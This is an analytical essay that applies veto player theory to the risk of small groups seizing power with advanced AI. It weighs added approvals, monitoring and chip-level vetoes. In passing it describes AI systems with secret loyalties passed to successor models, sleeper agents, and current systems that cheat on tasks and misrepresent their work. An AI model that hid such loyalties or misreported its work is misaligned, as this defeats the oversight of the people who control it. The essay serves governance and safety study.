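# Veto Players and AI Power Grabs: What Added Checks Protect and What They Cost

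## Veto players, veto points and AI power grabs

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Political scientists use the term to compare systems of government. A country where one party can pass any law has a single veto player, while a country with two legislative chambers, a president and a coalition cabinet has several. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry that a small group could use very capable AI systems to seize control of a state. Many of their proposals would create veto players by requiring such a group to get someone else's consent before it builds a powerful system, deploys it or gives it orders. Political scientists have studied the effects of adding veto players for three decades, though mostly in legislatures.

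### Veto players and veto points

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as individual or collective actors that must agree to any change of the status quo. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. The status quo is the policy or distribution of power that stays in force if nobody agrees on a replacement, so a veto player can defend it by doing nothing. Some veto players are institutional, such as a president or a second chamber. The partisan ones are the parties in a coalition government, each of which can block a bill by withdrawing its support.

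For example, suppose the US House of Representatives passes an increase in the fuel tax and the President is ready to sign it, but most senators oppose it. The tax stays as it is. The same would happen if only the House objected. The President's veto is weaker because two thirds of each chamber can override it, and Tsebelis noted that the President may like a law passed this way less than the old one.

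A veto point is the stage at which somebody can stop a decision. In the example, the Senate vote is the veto point, and the Senate majority is the veto player that holds it. The political scientist Ellen Immergut, who developed the idea, treats the two terms as two ways of describing the same thing. Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, pointed out that a veto point blocks a measure only if opponents use it. When one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, nobody expects the three to block one another, although each keeps its legal right to do so. An election can therefore add or remove a working veto without changing the constitution.

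Immergut reached this view by comparing health reform in Switzerland, France and Sweden. Private doctors in all three countries opposed the same kinds of reform, such as compulsory national insurance, controls on fees and salaried practice. In *Political Arenas*, Immergut (1990) asked why some of them succeeded. Organisation did not explain it, since Swedish doctors were the least successful even though well over 90% of them belonged to a single association, while estimates for the divided French unions ranged from under 40% to over 60%. According to Immergut, strikes never won doctors a political victory anywhere. Swiss doctors benefited from national referendums, in which voters rejected health insurance several times, and French doctors from a weak parliament that passed little. Swedish doctors had hardly any such opportunity to block reform.

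Immergut's comparison covers three countries and one kind of dispute, so it cannot show how large this effect is in general. She chose disputes over money because the doctors' interests in them were alike, which makes the comparison cleaner but narrower. Still, the finding suggests asking of any proposed check on AI whether a leader would at some stage need approval from engineers, judges or legislators who object to what the leader wants to do with an AI system. If not, their objections may have little effect, however many of them object and however strongly.

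### What counts as an AI power grab

An AI power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state or other major institution by a small group using advanced AI. It would have much in common with older kinds of coup, two of which Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send units to occupy important buildings and announce over the radio that the old government has fallen. They mainly need to convince the rest of the armed forces that everyone else has already accepted the new government, so Davidson thinks a tenth of the military can be enough. In a self-coup, which he calls an executive coup, a leader who lawfully holds office packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one restraint after another. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where it is hard to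 name the day on which democracy ended.

Both routes require many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove much of this requirement. They identify three risk factors.

**AI workforces loyal to one leader.** Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse an order, carry it out slowly or leak it. AI systems that replaced these people could simply obey. Forethought describes how this could happen without a conspiracy. During tension with a rival power, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists on being able to direct them as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when they conflict. The robots would then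 carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

An AI system with a **secret loyalty** appears to work for the institution that runs it while pursuing somebody else's interests. The main danger is that models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. A chief executive whose AI systems do most of the company's research could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after that, until a compromised system reached the armed forces. The report cites existing demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. It also acknowledges that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that in 2025 it would have been very hard to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed.

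**Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials might have sole use of systems that surpass human experts in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy. This would be dangerous even if the army had automated nothing. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress became much faster, a lead of a few months could make their systems enormously more capable than anyone else's. Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse, since someone with the best research systems could give an AI a hidden loyalty that outside auditors lacked the means to find.

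The report stresses that all three depend on AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. The first two also require governments and militaries to deploy it widely. Part of that gap has since narrowed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The paper also notes that current systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Anthropic's figures are self-reported and cover only software writing, so they bear on how soon a company could do its research with very few people but are not evidence that any army is close to replacing its soldiers.

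Power can also concentrate without a seizure. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a small group that makes existing institutions obsolete by amassing enormous wealth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if the growth rate keeps rising, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone follows the same growth path. Hadshar, as reported by Qureshi, also expects that power could concentrate without a coup. Such a process falls outside the definition of a power grab unless it involves an illegitimate seizure. It is also hard to stop with vetoes, because a veto requires an identifiable act that somebody can refuse to consent to, and a long series of lawful purchases may not include one.

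When a power grab depends on a specific act, the idea of a veto helps show what would be lost if AI replaced human staff. No constitution lists soldiers as veto players, and one soldier who refuses an order seldom stops it, but together soldiers hold something close to a veto over a coup because the officers who plan it need enough of them to go along. A loyal AI workforce would remove that unwritten veto. One response is to write new vetoes into law or contracts, and another is to train the AI itself to refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But the company that trains a model to refuse may also be able to undo that training, so someone outside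 the model still has to oversee the training.

### Veto, monitoring and reversal

Only some checks on power are vetoes. A simple way to identify them is to ask what happens if the person doing the checking stays silent.

Under a veto, an action does not go ahead unless the veto holder approves it. Forethought suggests, for instance, that AI models might decline certain sensitive research until several named people have signed off on it. Under monitoring, the work goes ahead but someone else is told about it, perhaps through a log of what users ask the model to do or an automatic alert to outsiders when someone requests help with a coup. Punishment and reversal come after the act has begun or ended, as when an auditor reads the logs and reports the offender, a court annuls an order, or an officer uses an off-switch to shut down weapons that have joined a coup.

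A proposal's label may not show whether it creates a veto. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring independent parties to evaluate AI systems before a company deploys them internally. This would give the evaluators a veto only if the company had to wait for a favourable answer before deploying. If the company may deploy the system whatever the evaluators find, the evaluation is a form of monitoring, even though it takes place beforehand.

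Each kind of check has drawbacks. A veto delays every act it covers, including harmless ones. Monitoring causes less delay, but it helps only if someone with the power to intervene finds out before the act is complete. Reversal lets people act and corrects them later, which works fairly well for most policy, since legislatures can repeal bad taxes and voters can dismiss bad governments. It is less suited to power grabs, because people who seize power may then control the courts, the police and the next election, which would otherwise hold them to account. Forethought adds that coup leaders with advanced AI could perhaps stay in power indefinitely. If that is right, checks that operate before the act deserve more weight against a power grab than they do in ordinary government. How much more depends on how likely a seizure is, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

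### What an added veto might do

A law might require an AI company to get approval from an independent board before using a new model for the company's research. The board might then refuse a chief executive who wants the model to answer to him alone, as the law's supporters intend.

The board could also reject a model that would have helped hospitals repair their computer systems before an attack, or take four months to decide on it. Blocking or delaying legitimate action in this way is called obstruction. The board might also be captured, meaning that it falls under the control of someone whose interests it should check or ignore. Chan and colleagues, who generally favour more oversight, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. A captured board would then be worse than no board, because it would give the favoured company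 the exclusive access that makes a power grab easier.

A leader may also bypass a veto by reaching the same result through a route where the veto does not apply. Emergencies are the classic route. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that states have historically expanded their authority during pandemics, security threats and economic shocks through measures that avoid the normal democratic checks. Forethought fears that a head of state could use emergency powers to deploy AI systems in this way. It adds that if rules against misuse are overly cautious and burdensome, a leader who wants power will find it easier to justify removing them. The obstruction a veto causes may therefore help a leader justify bypassing it.

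An added veto is worthwhile if it prevents enough seizures of power, or makes them difficult enough, to outweigh the legitimate action it blocks and the new opportunities it creates for someone to capture or bypass it. No AI power grab of the kind Forethought describes is on record, so the evidence has to come mainly from governments, militaries and laboratory committees. People who accept that the danger is real disagree about whether added vetoes are worthwhile, and they take three broad positions.

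- **More vetoes:** powerful AI should require the consent of more independent people and bodies, because a seizure may be impossible to undo and every additional refusal is another chance to stop it.
- **Fewer vetoes:** governments and developers need clear authority to act quickly, because delay has victims too, and institutions that cannot act tempt leaders to push them aside.
- **Faster and temporary vetoes:** a small number of people should be able to halt a dangerous act at once, but the halt should lapse or go to a wider body for review unless others renew it.

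## How veto player theory works, and what changes when the threat is a seizure

George Tsebelis set out veto player theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* to compare how easily different political systems change their policies. The theory is about ordinary lawmaking, and coups play almost no part in it. One example with a little arithmetic is enough to explain its main ideas, and it also helps explain what the theory misses when somebody seizes power.

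### A worked example

Suppose a country has to decide how far its government may use autonomous AI forces at home, meaning armed robots and drones that act without a person controlling each one. The possible rules run from 0, where the government may not use such forces at home, to 10, where it may use them there without limits. The present rule, called the status quo, is at 4, which might let the forces guard military bases but not police a demonstration.

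The current rule is 4. The president would most like a rule of 9, and the majority in the legislature would most like 6. The theory assumes that everyone prefers whichever rule is closer to their own favourite. The current rule is two points from the legislature's favourite, so the legislature would welcome anything between 4 and 8. The president would welcome anything above 4. If both must agree, the rule can move anywhere between 4 and 8.

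This set of possible replacements is the winset. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) uses its size to measure policy stability, which he defines as the impossibility of changing the status quo significantly. Policy is more stable when the winset is small, because only minor changes can pass and they may not be worth the trouble of negotiating.

Suppose the constitution also requires the consent of a court whose judges favour 3. They would accept only rules between 2 and 4, and neither the president nor the legislature wants any of those. The winset is therefore empty, and the rule stays at 4 even though two of the three veto players want to loosen it.

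Adding a veto player does not always have this effect. Suppose the constitution had added, instead of the court, a council that favours 7. The council would have accepted anything between 4 and 10, which includes every change on which the president and the legislature could agree, so its veto would have changed nothing. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. Any player who stands between two existing ones is absorbed wherever the status quo is, because a change that brings the rule closer to both 6 and 9 also brings it closer to 7. Tsebelis (2000) proved a general version of this for policies with any number of dimensions in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*.

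His example is the French president, who must sign ordinances, a kind of government decree. The signature is a formality when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority, but President François Mitterrand refused to sign when he governed alongside a right-wing majority. Likewise, requiring another signature on AI decisions adds no protection if it comes from a review board whose members think like the executives already making the decision.

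The core is the set of rules that nobody can change, because at least one veto player would object to any move. With only the president and the legislature, it runs from 6 to 9. A rule of 7 would survive, since the president would refuse to lower it and the legislature would refuse to raise it. The status quo of 4 lies outside this range, so the two could change it. Adding the court widens the core to 3 through 9, which includes 4. Tsebelis credits the first coherent analysis along these lines to Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller's *The Core of the Constitution* (1987). He built his own theory on the winset because a core often doesn't exist when assemblies vote on several issues at once.

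The winset shows which rules are possible but not which of them will result. That depends heavily on the agenda setter, the player who makes the proposal that others can only accept or reject. Without the court, the same two vetoes can produce rules almost two points apart. A president who sets the agenda would propose a rule just under 8, which the legislature barely prefers to 4. A legislature that sets the agenda would propose 6, and the president would accept it because 6 is closer to 9 than 4 is.

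Tsebelis argues that in presidential systems the legislature usually has the advantage of making the proposal, since it writes the bill and the president can only sign or veto it. In parliamentary systems the government has this advantage. A board that can only approve or reject an AI developer's plan is in the weaker position, and may end up accepting something close to the worst plan it can tolerate. But once the court's veto has emptied the winset, no proposal can pass, so it no longer matters who makes it.

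### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, because the new player can only rule out options that the others would have accepted. Tsebelis illustrates this with the European Union. By convention, national governments in the Council of Ministers used to decide unanimously, so each had a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 let a qualified majority decide many matters. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The change in voting was probably not the only cause, since the governments agreed to it partly because they already wanted a single market.

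The distance between veto players often matters more than their number. A court that favoured 5 would have left a winset between 4 and 6, while a court at 3 leaves none. The council at 7 has no effect. Tsebelis found an early version of this idea in James Madison, who argued in the *Federalist Papers* that the more two legislative chambers differed, the less likely they were to conspire.

The third factor is cohesion, meaning how far the members of a collective veto player agree among themselves. In a divided chamber, a proposal that one majority rejects may win the support of another, so change is easier than it would be if the chamber were a single person. Tsebelis describes this effect geometrically for policies with two dimensions, such as the sizes of the defence and social security budgets. He plots each member's preferred combination as a point and draws the smallest circle that touches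 every line dividing the members in half. If the circle has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo, every proposal that a majority could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of the centre. For a single person or a perfectly united party, *r* is zero, so the limit is *d*. Tsebelis thinks this helps explain how smaller changes to American health care could pass after President Clinton's ambitious plan had failed.

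The effect of cohesion reverses when a body needs more than a simple majority. Members who disagree will rarely produce a two-thirds majority for anything, so disagreement makes change harder. This matters for k-of-n approval, where an action needs consent from at least k of n designated people or bodies. Raising k shrinks the winset and may empty it.

Absent members have much the same effect as a higher voting threshold. The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to propose amendments under certain procedures. If a quarter of them are away, two thirds of those present must agree, and if half are away, everyone present must. Similarly, an AI review board with a five-of-nine rule would need five votes out of six if it could not reach three members. A member who always votes no makes approval harder in the same way. In an emergency, a rule that looks moderate may therefore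 come close to requiring unanimity.

### A test on labour laws, and its critics

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws and government decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He took them from an International Labour Organization database and an international encyclopedia of labour law. He expected governments to produce fewer significant laws when they contained more parties and when those parties were further apart ideologically, and more when they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The data supported these expectations. The link between ideological distance and fewer laws held after he controlled for how long each government lasted and how far it differed from the one before.

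The effect was modest. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, reported that the most ideologically diverse government produced on average about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. The result also depended heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which had been in office for a very long time. Without them, the relationship would not have been statistically significant.

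Ganghof's main criticism, which applies beyond this one study, is that scholars often decide ad hoc who the veto players are and what they want. A proper test of the theory requires knowing both. Tsebelis estimated the parties' preferences mainly from experts' scores on a general left-right scale. The scores did not change over time and were only a rough guide to what a party thought about working hours. Ganghof suspects that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the scores and kept the theory. If so, passing the test could not really confirm the theory either.

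Identifying the veto players is no easier. In one study of pension reform that Ganghof discusses, the British government made significant concessions although it was supposed to be a single veto player. The researcher explained this by dividing the British executive into several players. Perhaps that was accurate, but a researcher who is free to split or merge players after seeing the outcome can explain almost any outcome.

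Something similar happened with a well-known finding by the political scientist David Mayhew. He found that the US Congress passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both, which looks like evidence against the theory. Tsebelis replied that the opposition party nearly always has a veto, because a minority of senators can block most major bills by filibuster, which takes 60 of the 100 votes to end. This explanation is reasonable because the filibuster is a real rule, but it also shows how counting vetoes differently can turn a result that seems to contradict the theory into one that supports it.

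German tax policy poses a problem for absorption. Tsebelis expects parties with a veto to appoint constitutional judges who share their views, so the court usually adds no further check. According to Ganghof, German judges and politicians agreed in principle that different kinds of income should be taxed equally. But the politicians also had to think about budgets and elections, so they nearly always favoured exceptions. The judges did not face those pressures, and the court became a crucial veto player. An AI oversight board might likewise turn out more independent than the people who appointed it expected, if its members face different pressures.

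Ganghof also doubts that players accept every small improvement. An opposition party may reject a bill it mildly likes because passing it would help the government win the next election. He represents this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its favourite policy that a party will accept, divided by its current distance. In the example, a legislature with a ratio of 0.6 would accept only rules within 1.2 points of 6, so the president could get no more than 7.2 instead of nearly 8. A veto can therefore be stronger than the basic model implies when its holder gains from the other side's failure.

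Some of the work that Tsebelis had cited before Ganghof wrote is less exposed to these objections. Tsebelis predicted that countries with many veto players would keep their existing patterns of deficits and inflation, whereas several economists had argued that more veto players lead to larger deficits or higher inflation. Robert Franzese found the pattern Tsebelis predicted in budget deficits, which stayed high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman found it in inflation when he compared 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Federal countries, which have many veto players, tended to keep inflation low if they were rich and high if they were developing. Treisman's comparison does not depend on scores for what each party wants, although treating federal countries as having many veto players is also a coding decision.

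Ganghof concluded that the theory may be better understood as a coherent framework than as a set of testable claims, and it seems fair to use it that way for AI. Its basic logic is sound, because requiring another person's consent cannot widen the range of changes everyone agrees on. Predicting what a particular veto will do is much harder. Researchers can estimate a political party's views from decades of votes and manifestos, but they would have nothing comparable for a new board deciding about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

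### When nobody asks for permission

All of this assumes that a refusal leaves the rule at 4. In ordinary politics it does, because officials, soldiers and companies do not act on a bill that has failed to become law. But a president can order AI forces onto the streets without first proposing a rule of 9. If the forces obey, he has put that rule into practice, whatever the size of the winset.

Tsebelis's rules for counting veto players leave out army officers and influential ministers because they hold a veto in only some countries. This omission does little harm in a study of labour laws, but a study of coups that followed the same rules would leave out the unwritten veto that soldiers and officers hold together, which AI forces could remove.

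The theory can still be useful for a seizure that depends on somebody's cooperation, as long as the analyst counts the people who can actually stop it. Suppose the AI forces start only when a second official enters a code. That official can stop them by refusing, even if the president ignores the law, unless the president can get the code some other way. A court needs other people to enforce its rulings. If machines that obey the president have replaced those people, the court has lost most of its power to stop him, even though its constitutional role is unchanged.

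A leader can also legally avoid a veto. When Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances, the majority introduced the same measures as bills in parliament, where he had no veto. Emergency powers may offer a more dangerous way around a veto. The list of veto players can also change, although the basic model takes it as given. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) noted that some democracies, including Denmark, have abolished institutional veto players such as upper houses. They found that more restrictive institutional veto players were more likely to be weakened or abolished, unless their political make-up consistently matched that of the bodies they checked.

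### When the veto protects a usurper

Suppose the president has deployed the forces without permission and nobody stopped him, so the rule in practice is now 9. The legislature and the court both want to go back to 4. The president still holds his lawful veto, and 9 is the rule he likes best.

| Veto player | Favourite rule | Would accept instead of 4 | Would accept instead of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
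| President | 9 | Anything above 4 | Nothing |
| Legislature | 6 | Between 4 and 8 | Between 3 and 9 |
| Court | 3 | Between 2 and 4 | Anything below 9 |
| All three together | – | Nothing | Nothing |

Because all three must agree to change the rule, it stayed at 4 before the seizure and stays at 9 afterwards. The seizure changed what happens when they fail to agree, but not anyone's preferences.

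Bargaining would not help much even if the president had gone further than he liked. If he had set the rule at 10, he would agree to lower it, but only to just above 8, because anything lower is further from his favourite than 10 is. The legislature and the court would accept, since they like 10 even less. The settlement would be lawful, but it would leave the rule about twice as loose as it was before he changed it.

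A legislature that could decide alone would have loosened the rule from 4 to 6 in ordinary times and, after the seizure, voted to bring it back from 9 to 6. The extra vetoes protect the stricter rule better until somebody breaks it, but then make it harder to restore by law.

Tsebelis argues that people who like the status quo should want a political system that preserves it, and people who dislike it should want one that can change it, so he does not claim that stability is good in itself. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, he gives examples of when decisive government is desirable, including countries where a small minority controls the state, such as France before the Revolution and South Africa in what was then its recent past. An AI power grab would create another such country. Treisman's inflation figures also support this view, since federalism seems to have preserved bad monetary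 policy as effectively as good.

The danger may be smaller than the example suggests. The court might declare the deployment void, which would mean that the lawful rule had stayed at 4 and no new law was needed to restore it. The legislature might remove the president from office. A constitution can also let a large legislative majority override his veto, as in the United States. With an override, only the legislature and the court would be veto players, the core would shrink to the range from 3 to 6, and they could change a rule of 9. The legislature would still need enough votes for the override, and somebody would have to make the forces obey the new law.

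How much a veto helps a usurper also depends on the kind of seizure. A general who overthrows the government relies on force and has little use for a legal veto, but in a self-coup, many officials may keep treating the leader's veto as valid. The problem is therefore most serious when the person likely to seize power already holds a veto.

A leader may not need to seize power openly. Tsebelis argues that when veto players cannot agree on a new law, judges and officials gain freedom to interpret the old one, because nobody can pass a law to correct them. He thinks this helps explain why the US Supreme Court could order school desegregation without fear that politicians would overrule it. He also notes that the European Court of Justice became less important after 1987, when governments no longer had to be unanimous.

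In the example, the defence ministry might reinterpret a rule everyone had understood as 4 to permit 9. The legislature and the court would object, but the president would veto any law clarifying the rule. The court could rule against the ministry if somebody brought a case, but the ruling would have an effect only if the ministry obeyed it.

### When the rule stays the same and the technology does not

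A rule can come to permit more without any change in its wording. Suppose the rule at 4 lets the government keep 500 armed drones at sites inside the country. When the rule passed, 500 drones could guard a few buildings. A few years later, better software lets the same number control a city. What the government can do under the rule has moved from 4 to perhaps 7, and because the wording didn't change, the government didn't need consent from the court or the legislature.

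The vetoes then block anyone who wants to restore the old limit. A rule of 7 lies inside the core, and the president would refuse to lower it. Tsebelis notes in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because failing to agree may leave things worse than they were before. With AI, veto players who fail to agree on a new rule this year may have less control than they had last year.

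Tsebelis expects systems with many veto players to adapt badly to sudden changes from outside. Ganghof points out that such a change may also alter what the veto players want. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left and right governments in other countries followed, including Australia's Labor government. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve, so even parties with a veto came to agree, and the number of veto players mattered much less.

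A frightening accident with AI forces could have a similar effect. If it moved the president's favourite rule from 9 to 5, all three veto players would prefer any rule between 5 and 7 to a rule of 7, and they could tighten the law. Gradual software improvements may never create such an opportunity. One remedy is to limit what the forces can do instead of how many there are, or to require fresh consent for every major upgrade. The veto would then cover the growth in power as well as the wording of the law, but somebody would have to decide which upgrades are major.

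## The case for requiring more consents

People who want more vetoes over powerful AI usually start by arguing that soldiers, officials and engineers have an unwritten veto today, because they can refuse to cooperate, and that they would lose it if machines replaced them. They want laws, contracts and technical controls to give named people or bodies a similar power to refuse.

### The refusals that automation removes

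*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) lists the "implicit guardrails" that would disappear, meaning restraints that exist because people staff an institution. Most soldiers would not fire on civilians even if ordered to. Employees can quit, and talented people can decline to join a project. Someone may tell the press about a crime, and fear of this sometimes deters leaders from committing it. Conspiracies become harder to hold together as more people join. Capable people often refuse to serve a tyrant, who then has to rely on less capable ones.

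One of Fisher's examples is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was monitoring an early-warning system in 1983 and reported its alarm as false instead of passing it on as an attack. Fisher credits him with saving the world by refusing to launch nuclear weapons, but Petrov did not disobey a launch order. The case still supports the argument, because a machine that simply relayed alarms would have passed this one on as an attack.

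Only some of these guardrails resemble vetoes. Whistleblowing is a form of monitoring, while the unwritten veto belongs to a group that the leader cannot do without, such as the engineers who build a company's models. Forethought describes how such a group could lose its veto. In its scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. No law forbids building a hidden loyalty into the next model, so the finished system will do it when instructed, whereas the engineers might have refused.

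People have never reliably refused to take part in coups or abuses. Forethought notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and Fisher accepts that soldiers commit many abuses in war. The argument requires only that people sometimes refuse and that leaders worry about it. How much this worry deters leaders is hard to measure, because a leader who expects soldiers to refuse may never give the order. Whether formal vetoes have stopped seizures of power is a separate historical question.

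Fisher argues that existing laws and institutions depend on these informal checks. Like a court, a committee that oversees the users of AI needs people to enforce its rulings. Without them, it might not even learn that a user had ignored a ruling. If a rule requires three officials to sign a military order, the weapons themselves would therefore have to check for the signatures.

He also thinks there is little time. Societies developed today's safeguards over thousands of years of trial and error, while automation may take only a few years and a failure may leave nobody able to try again. If AI made society move ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would be like forty years in office. But Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to expand their own oversight. He does not want to slow AI down, because he fears losing a race with China. His book therefore supports the diagnosis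 more than it supports any particular list of vetoes.

### Madison's argument in Federalist 51

James Madison made an older form of the case in Federalist 51, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He considered elections the main control on a government but thought experience had shown the need for further precautions. He wanted the officials in each branch to have both the constitutional means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who jealously guards the Senate's powers can then protect the public without being more virtuous than the president. Madison also wanted two legislative chambers chosen in different ways, and he saw the division between state and federal government as a second layer of security.

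Both of his conditions, means and motive, apply to AI. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss may have the means to refuse a request but little motive to do so. A rival company or an opposition party has a strong motive, but it needs a legal or technical way to stop the act.

Madison also thought that an absolute presidential veto over legislation might be neither safe nor sufficient. A president might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. Modern supporters of added vetoes have to answer the same objection for each person they would give a veto.

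### Who would have to agree to what

**Orders to military AI.** Forethought wants no single person to control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and proposes two designs. In one, each small group of weapons has a different commanding officer, so a general can assemble a large force only through human subordinates. In the other, a large group acts as a unit, but orders to it take effect only after several senior officials approve them. Bigger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

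Dividing a force among many officers protects against a plot differently from requiring several people to approve its use. Imagine 1,000 armed drones divided equally among 40 officers. A plotter who needs 400 drones has to win over 16 officers, and each refusal deprives him of only 25 drones. If using the whole force instead requires three signatures, he has to win over only three people, but any one of them can stop him. Any one of them could also block a legitimate defence of the country. A court could hardly review every order in a battle, so its veto would work better for standing permissions, such as leave to operate inside the country, than for single strikes.

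A veto holder should not also be able to give orders. Forethought warns that AI systems trained to defer completely to a committee's reading of the law would allow the committee to stage a coup. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature today, the military would probably ignore it, but fully obedient AI systems would comply.

**Sensitive AI research.** Forethought proposes that AI models should wait for several people to sign off on certain research, because a model may be unable to tell a legitimate request from a conspirator's. For example, an auditor testing methods for detecting hidden loyalties may need to build a model that has one, and a conspirator would make much the same request. Projects that use more computing power would need more signatures, because they are more likely to produce a hidden loyalty that outsiders can't detect or a powerful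 model without guardrails that make it refuse harmful requests. Several people might also have to approve any access to a model without guardrails. These controls would have to bind even the most senior executives, and the rule would need to count related projects together so that an executive couldn't avoid it by splitting a big project into small ones.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies set up a board and a team to supervise how the companies use their own most advanced systems. The board would hold a veto only if the company needed its agreement to start using a system.

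A contract could let an AI company and a government each veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. Forethought considers this one of its more promising ideas because contracts are relatively easy to put in place and a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own. Anthropic's contract dispute with the US government has tested the second claim. Contracts offer no protection when the company's leaders and the head of state are working together. To cover that case, a law would have to require a third party's approval.

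Some people want the United States to combine its most advanced AI development in a single national project. Forethought would rather avoid this unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If it happens, legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project, and no official inside it should be able to decide too much alone.

These overseers would need an early veto to stop a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of such a project passes a secret loyalty through successive models until it reaches the army. The overseers would have needed a veto when he replaced the researchers with AI or changed how the project trained its models. A veto over the army's later purchase would not have helped, because outside testers had found nothing and the veto holders would have seen no reason to refuse.

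Forethought also suggests sharing decisions between countries and mentions the 1943 Quebec Agreement as a model. Under it, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

**Computing hardware.** States could also hold vetoes over one another through the chips that run AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a proposed AI chip with an added security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove which computations the chip had run, or block those that break agreed rules. In the simplest form of mutual veto, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding an operating licence. A narrower veto would be harder to build and would cover only new kinds of frontier training runs and larger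 deployments of existing models. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto often. Its main value would be to help a state that had fallen behind bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

States might also have to agree on any change to the rules in the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, should sign each update. An update would expire after perhaps three months, and any chip that hadn't received a new one would lock. One state could then threaten to shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. The threat would be worst if that state had secretly learned how to bypass the lock on its own chips.

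To prevent this, a majority of approvers could extend the existing rules. With only three approvers, two could still refuse together and make demands of the third. If a single approver could extend the rules, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the single-state veto, on the grounds that AI development could endanger everyone and should need the consent of all the major parties. The veto would be more practical if it applied only to research chips, so that a refusal did not also shut down systems already in use.

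A veto over new training runs lets the most cautious state stop development, while a veto over new rules lets the least cautious state stop regulation, because a new restriction passes only if every approver thinks the danger justifies it.

States would also need a reason to stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie give the value of continued cooperation as 1 and call the value of winning an AI race *W*. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins it, cheating does not pay as long as

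*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating (*W* = 1.5) and *p* is 10%, *q* has to stay below about 74%. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit falls to about 56%. In the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this assumption may understate the temptation to cheat.

They conclude that an agreement in which states only verify each other's behaviour would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. With verification alone, the other states could respond as soon as they caught a cheater, whereas enforcement would leave them restricted by their own chips while the cheater moved ahead. This is awkward for supporters of vetoes, because it suggests that monitoring might sometimes last longer than vetoes.

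Vetoes between states also do little by themselves to stop a leader from using AI against their own population. A government that issued all the operating licences in its territory would gain power over every user there. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that a user's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related control in January 2025, under which industrial-scale computing hardware would run only while designated signatories regularly renewed their approval. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), the aim was a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99%. This is a very broad veto, and a veto in the strict sense, because the machines would stop if the signatories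 did nothing.

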